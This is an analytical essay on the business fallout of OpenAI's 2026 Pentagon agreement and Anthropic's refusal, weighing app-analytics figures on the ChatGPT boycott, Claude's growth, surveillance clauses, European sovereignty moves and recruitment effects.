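When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement at the end of February 2026, angry users spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X and posted guides for moving to Claude. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some accused the company of opportunism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported Anthropic's stand before signing. Altman later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" (Shopifreaks, *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April*, 2026).

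The most widely quoted figure comes from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. The average daily change over the previous 30 days had been 9%.

A 295% rise means that almost four times as many people deleted the app as on Friday, but it doesn't measure the share of users who left. For example, if an app had 100 million American users and 100,000 of them deleted it on an ordinary day, a 295% rise would bring that to 395,000, which is still less than 0.4% of users.

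The 9% figure also exaggerates the growth in uninstalls, because it averages daily percentage changes in a number that goes up and down. If uninstalls rise by 50% one day and fall by a third the next, they are back where they started, but the average change is a rise of about 8%. If uninstalls had grown by 9% every day, they would have been 13 times as high after a month. A better measure is the daily average from 28 February to 3 March, which was three times that of the previous 30 days.

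Someone who deletes an app can still use their account in a browser. But Lee found that American visits to ChatGPT's website were 17% lower on the Sunday than the previous week, so some people stopped using it for a while. Daily use of the app in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday but was only 2% lower than the previous week, which suggests that much of the drop was an ordinary weekend dip. Worldwide, daily use rose 3% on the Monday.

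The boycott's organizers claimed 2.5 million participants, a number that combines website pledges, social media shares and app data, according to The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*. SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* describes the total as "engagements". Even if 2.5 million people had left, they would be about 0.3% of the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI had just announced, according to the technology news site 9to5Mac. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) noted that, besides the Pentagon deal, some boycotters cited a political donation by OpenAI's president.

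### Whether users came back

Figures from later in 2026 cover all users together, so they give only indirect evidence of whether the boycotters returned. Direct evidence would require tracking the people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend.

ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April, according to Sensor Tower figures relayed by Techyes (2026). But ChatGPT also had 78% more monthly users in April than a year earlier, so the share of users who deleted the app was about 30% higher. In March that share was probably two to three times as high as a year earlier. Most of the extra departures therefore stopped within two months.

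People often stop using chatbots and start again even without a boycott. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from another app analytics firm, found that in any given month half of casual users stop and about a quarter of lapsed users return. If the boycotters had returned at that rate, about 82% would have used a chatbot app again within six months. But people who left in protest may be less likely to return than people who lost interest, and some of them will have come back to a different chatbot.

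ChatGPT's market share was already falling three weeks before the deal (Fortune, 2026). The table gives Apptopia's estimates of each app's share of daily American users among seven leading chatbot apps.

| Month | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February 2026 | 42% | Nearly 4% |
| March 2026 | 38.7% | 10% |
| April 2026 | 38.1% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share fell by about three points in February, almost entirely before the deal, and by about three more in March. The deal may have prolonged the decline, but it didn't visibly speed it up.

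A product can also grow while its share falls. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) says ChatGPT's app reached one billion monthly users in May. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that visits to ChatGPT by app and web were flat until June, then rose to a record 61 billion in September. Any lasting damage from the boycott is too small to see in these totals.

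### Whether Claude kept its gains

Claude mostly kept its new audience. Visits to its website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April and have stayed near 950 million a month since May, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*. The share of new users still visiting after six months rose from 25% to 45%. The number of paying customers also grew, by about 75% between January and mid-May, and growth continued after the spike in March, according to card payments cited in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

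Apptopia found that by August the Claude app's daily American users were 12.4% below their June peak, and its downloads were 57% below their March high. Most of its competitors were shrinking too. Excluding Microsoft's Copilot, which was closing its consumer app, the market was 13.9% below its May peak. Claude's losses therefore look more like part of a general slump than the departure of users who had joined in protest.

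Claude is still much smaller than ChatGPT. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 60 times Claude's mobile audience in March and 14 times in August. These estimates are rough. Similarweb puts Claude's apps at 157 million monthly users, and 14 times that would be 2.2 billion, more than double the ChatGPT audience that Sensor Tower reported in May.

It is hard to say how much of Anthropic's growth came from refusing the Pentagon. Apptopia credited mainly better products and advertising, and noted that the app's position had been improving since late January. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements alone raised daily use by 11%, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) reports that the steepest rise in new subscribers ran from late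 January through February, so it began before the deal but overlapped with news of the dispute.

Many of the new users kept using ChatGPT. Apptopia found that 66% of Claude's app users also used ChatGPT in May. It also found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT in the 30 days after the download than in the 30 days before. A plausible explanation is that the dispute gave Anthropic a lot of free publicity, and people who tried Claude stayed because they liked it.

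The contract in the sample offer would bring in 1% of the developer's revenue, so losing customers who bring in another 1% would cancel that income. The evidence from OpenAI doesn't show a lasting loss that large, but it can't rule one out.

### Foreigners and the words "U.S. persons"

OpenAI's amended contract bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the company's systems for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In American surveillance law, a U.S. person is roughly a citizen, a permanent resident or an American company, so the promise does not cover foreigners living abroad. ChatGPT has a billion monthly users, and far more of them must be outside the United States than inside it.

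Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, calls this focus on Americans "ridiculous and irresponsible". It argues that a consumer company would never publish a privacy policy that protected only its American customers, and asks why the same company may sign a military contract on those terms. The group also cites the UN human rights chief, who said that indiscriminate mass surveillance is unlawful because nobody can judge whether it is necessary and proportionate for each person. That reasoning applies equally to foreigners. Privacy International wants companies to protect everyone's privacy in every government contract, and to publish the contracts so outsiders can check them.

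The comparison with a privacy policy is inexact, because a privacy policy covers what customers give the company, while the contract's clause covers data that the Pentagon gets elsewhere. Supplying a model for a classified network doesn't by itself give the Pentagon access to the Lyon engineer's chats. Intelligence agencies also exist largely to spy on foreigners, so a clause that fully protected foreigners would rule out most of their work.

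A developer could still do better than OpenAI's wording. Turner's proposed limit for Google bars profiling people of any nationality unless someone has individually identified them for investigation. It would protect the engineer from bulk surveillance but allow an agency to spy on a foreign general.

Some foreign users seem to have joined the move to Claude. Soon after the dispute, it was the top free iPhone app in Canada, Germany, Ireland and Luxembourg as well as the United States, according to Roya News' *ChatGPT Alternative Claude Soars in Downloads Amid Major Boycott*. *국내 AI앱 1위는 챗GPT…추격하는 2위는* (주, 2026) reported that Claude had almost 1.5 million monthly users in South Korea by September and had ranked second to ChatGPT in new installations for five months. Neither ranking shows why people chose it. Anyone abroad who switched for protection from American spies misunderstood Anthropic's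 position, since its red line also covered only domestic surveillance.

### European governments are leaving Palantir for other reasons

European governments have moved some business away from American suppliers, though the clearest cases involve Palantir, not the frontier developers. In June 2026 France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, decided to replace Palantir's data tools with those of a French company, ChapsVision, only six months after renewing Palantir's contract (Stanciuc 2026, *France’s intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival*). In July the leaders of France and Germany promised to develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defense (Stanciuc 2026, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). By November, defense ministries across Europe were looking for ways to depend less on American technology (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues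 2026, *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*).

An intelligence service has little reason to object to a supplier that works for intelligence services, as ChapsVision now does. These buyers worry about relying on a company that another government can control, and a developer can't remove that worry by refusing defense work. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, but the June export order still led it to switch off its two best models worldwide. A European ministry that relied on those models would have lost them anyway.

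A defense contract could still add to the worry by giving the developer another reason to please Washington. Separating the two effects would require comparing American developers with and without such contracts, which the decisions about Palantir don't do. A German city that replaced ChatGPT with Claude might be reacting to OpenAI's work for the Pentagon, but if it replaced both with a European model, dependence on the United States would better explain the choice.

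Military experience can also attract allied governments. The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* reports that some officials say Europe has no exact equivalent to Palantir's scale and operational experience. *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, has accused European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology. Karp is defending his own sales, but a general who needs working software this year must still choose between independence and a proven product. A developer that had served the Pentagon well might therefore win allied armies as customers but lose some civilian buyers in the same countries.

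### Scientific partners and recruits

Scientists sometimes withhold cooperation over military ties, as they did in the 2018 boycott of KAIST, the South Korean university, but one short boycott is too little evidence to estimate how often a developer would lose a partner over a defense contract. A developer may want a hospital's scans to train a medical model, or a university's help in testing a new one. Some German universities have "civil clauses" that commit them to research for peaceful purposes, and they would have to decide whether working with a Pentagon contractor breaks that commitment. Objectors could cite such a clause, but it is debatable whether it applies to a joint cancer project with a company that also ranks military targets.

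The effect on recruiting is harder to study because people who never apply leave no record. The resignations at Google show that some researchers care enough to quit, but not how many others looked elsewhere from the start. A contract may also attract people who want to work on defense, such as the AI professionals who told CSET in 2019 that they were open to Pentagon projects.

Foreign recruits have a further reason to hesitate. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, so a researcher from India or France could not join classified projects. If those projects became important to the company, she might reasonably expect fewer chances of promotion.

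Even a developer with complete hiring records could miss a moderate effect of a defense contract on recruitment. Suppose 60% of candidates usually accept its offers and the contract lowers this to 57%. With 100 offers before the contract and 100 after, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The company would need more than 4,000 offers in each period to detect it reliably. It would learn more by asking candidates who decline why they did so, preferably through someone outside the company.

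### What refusing costs with the developer's own government

A developer can also lose trust by refusing. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk gave other customers reason to worry about buying from it. Amodei wrote in March that the designation left the "vast majority" of customers unaffected, because it plainly applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. But a news story reposted by LightSource described defense contractors dropping Claude and quoted a source who said companies with large defense contracts are "very strict in their interpretation" of such rules.

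Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, Nolan reported. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies tend to list every risk they can in a prospectus because investors may sue over an omission, so the warning doesn't show that much of this has happened.

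Anthropic's sales suggest that most businesses still trust it. According to the research firm Sacra, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the year to 30 September, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, and a company with a weaker product might have suffered more. But the evidence supports a serious loss of trust within the Pentagon and among its contractors, not a general loss among business customers.

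This kind of distrust is also harder to recover from than a boycott. Users leave one at a time and can reinstall an app in a minute, but a single official can shut a company out of a whole market, and the company may spend years in court trying to get back in.

### How to measure a lasting cost

A developer that accepted or refused the sample offer could measure the effect on each group, as long as it also considered other possible causes of the change.

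| Group | What would show a lasting cost | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People who left in the week of the announcement return less often than people who left in an ordinary week | A rival's better model or lower price |
| Foreign governments and firms | They renew fewer contracts with American developers that do defense work than with those that don't | Differences in the products they bought |
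| Scientific partners | More of them end or decline projects and cite the contract | Cuts to their own research budgets |
| Recruits | Fewer accept offers, especially for civilian teams | Better pay elsewhere |
| The developer's own government | After a refusal, civilian agencies and contractors also stop buying | A change of administration or a better rival |

In the earlier invented example, 100,000 people delete the app on an ordinary day and 395,000 delete it after the announcement. If 60% of the ordinary leavers return within six months, but only 45% of those who left after the announcement do, the developer permanently loses about 217,000 users instead of 40,000. The difference of 177,000 is less than 0.2% of its 100 million users, though the losses would accumulate over several such days.

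Outside firms can estimate app use, but only the developer knows which customers closed their accounts, what they paid and what reason they gave. It should start collecting this data at least six months before it announces a decision on defense work, because it can't ask customers who left last year for their reasons.
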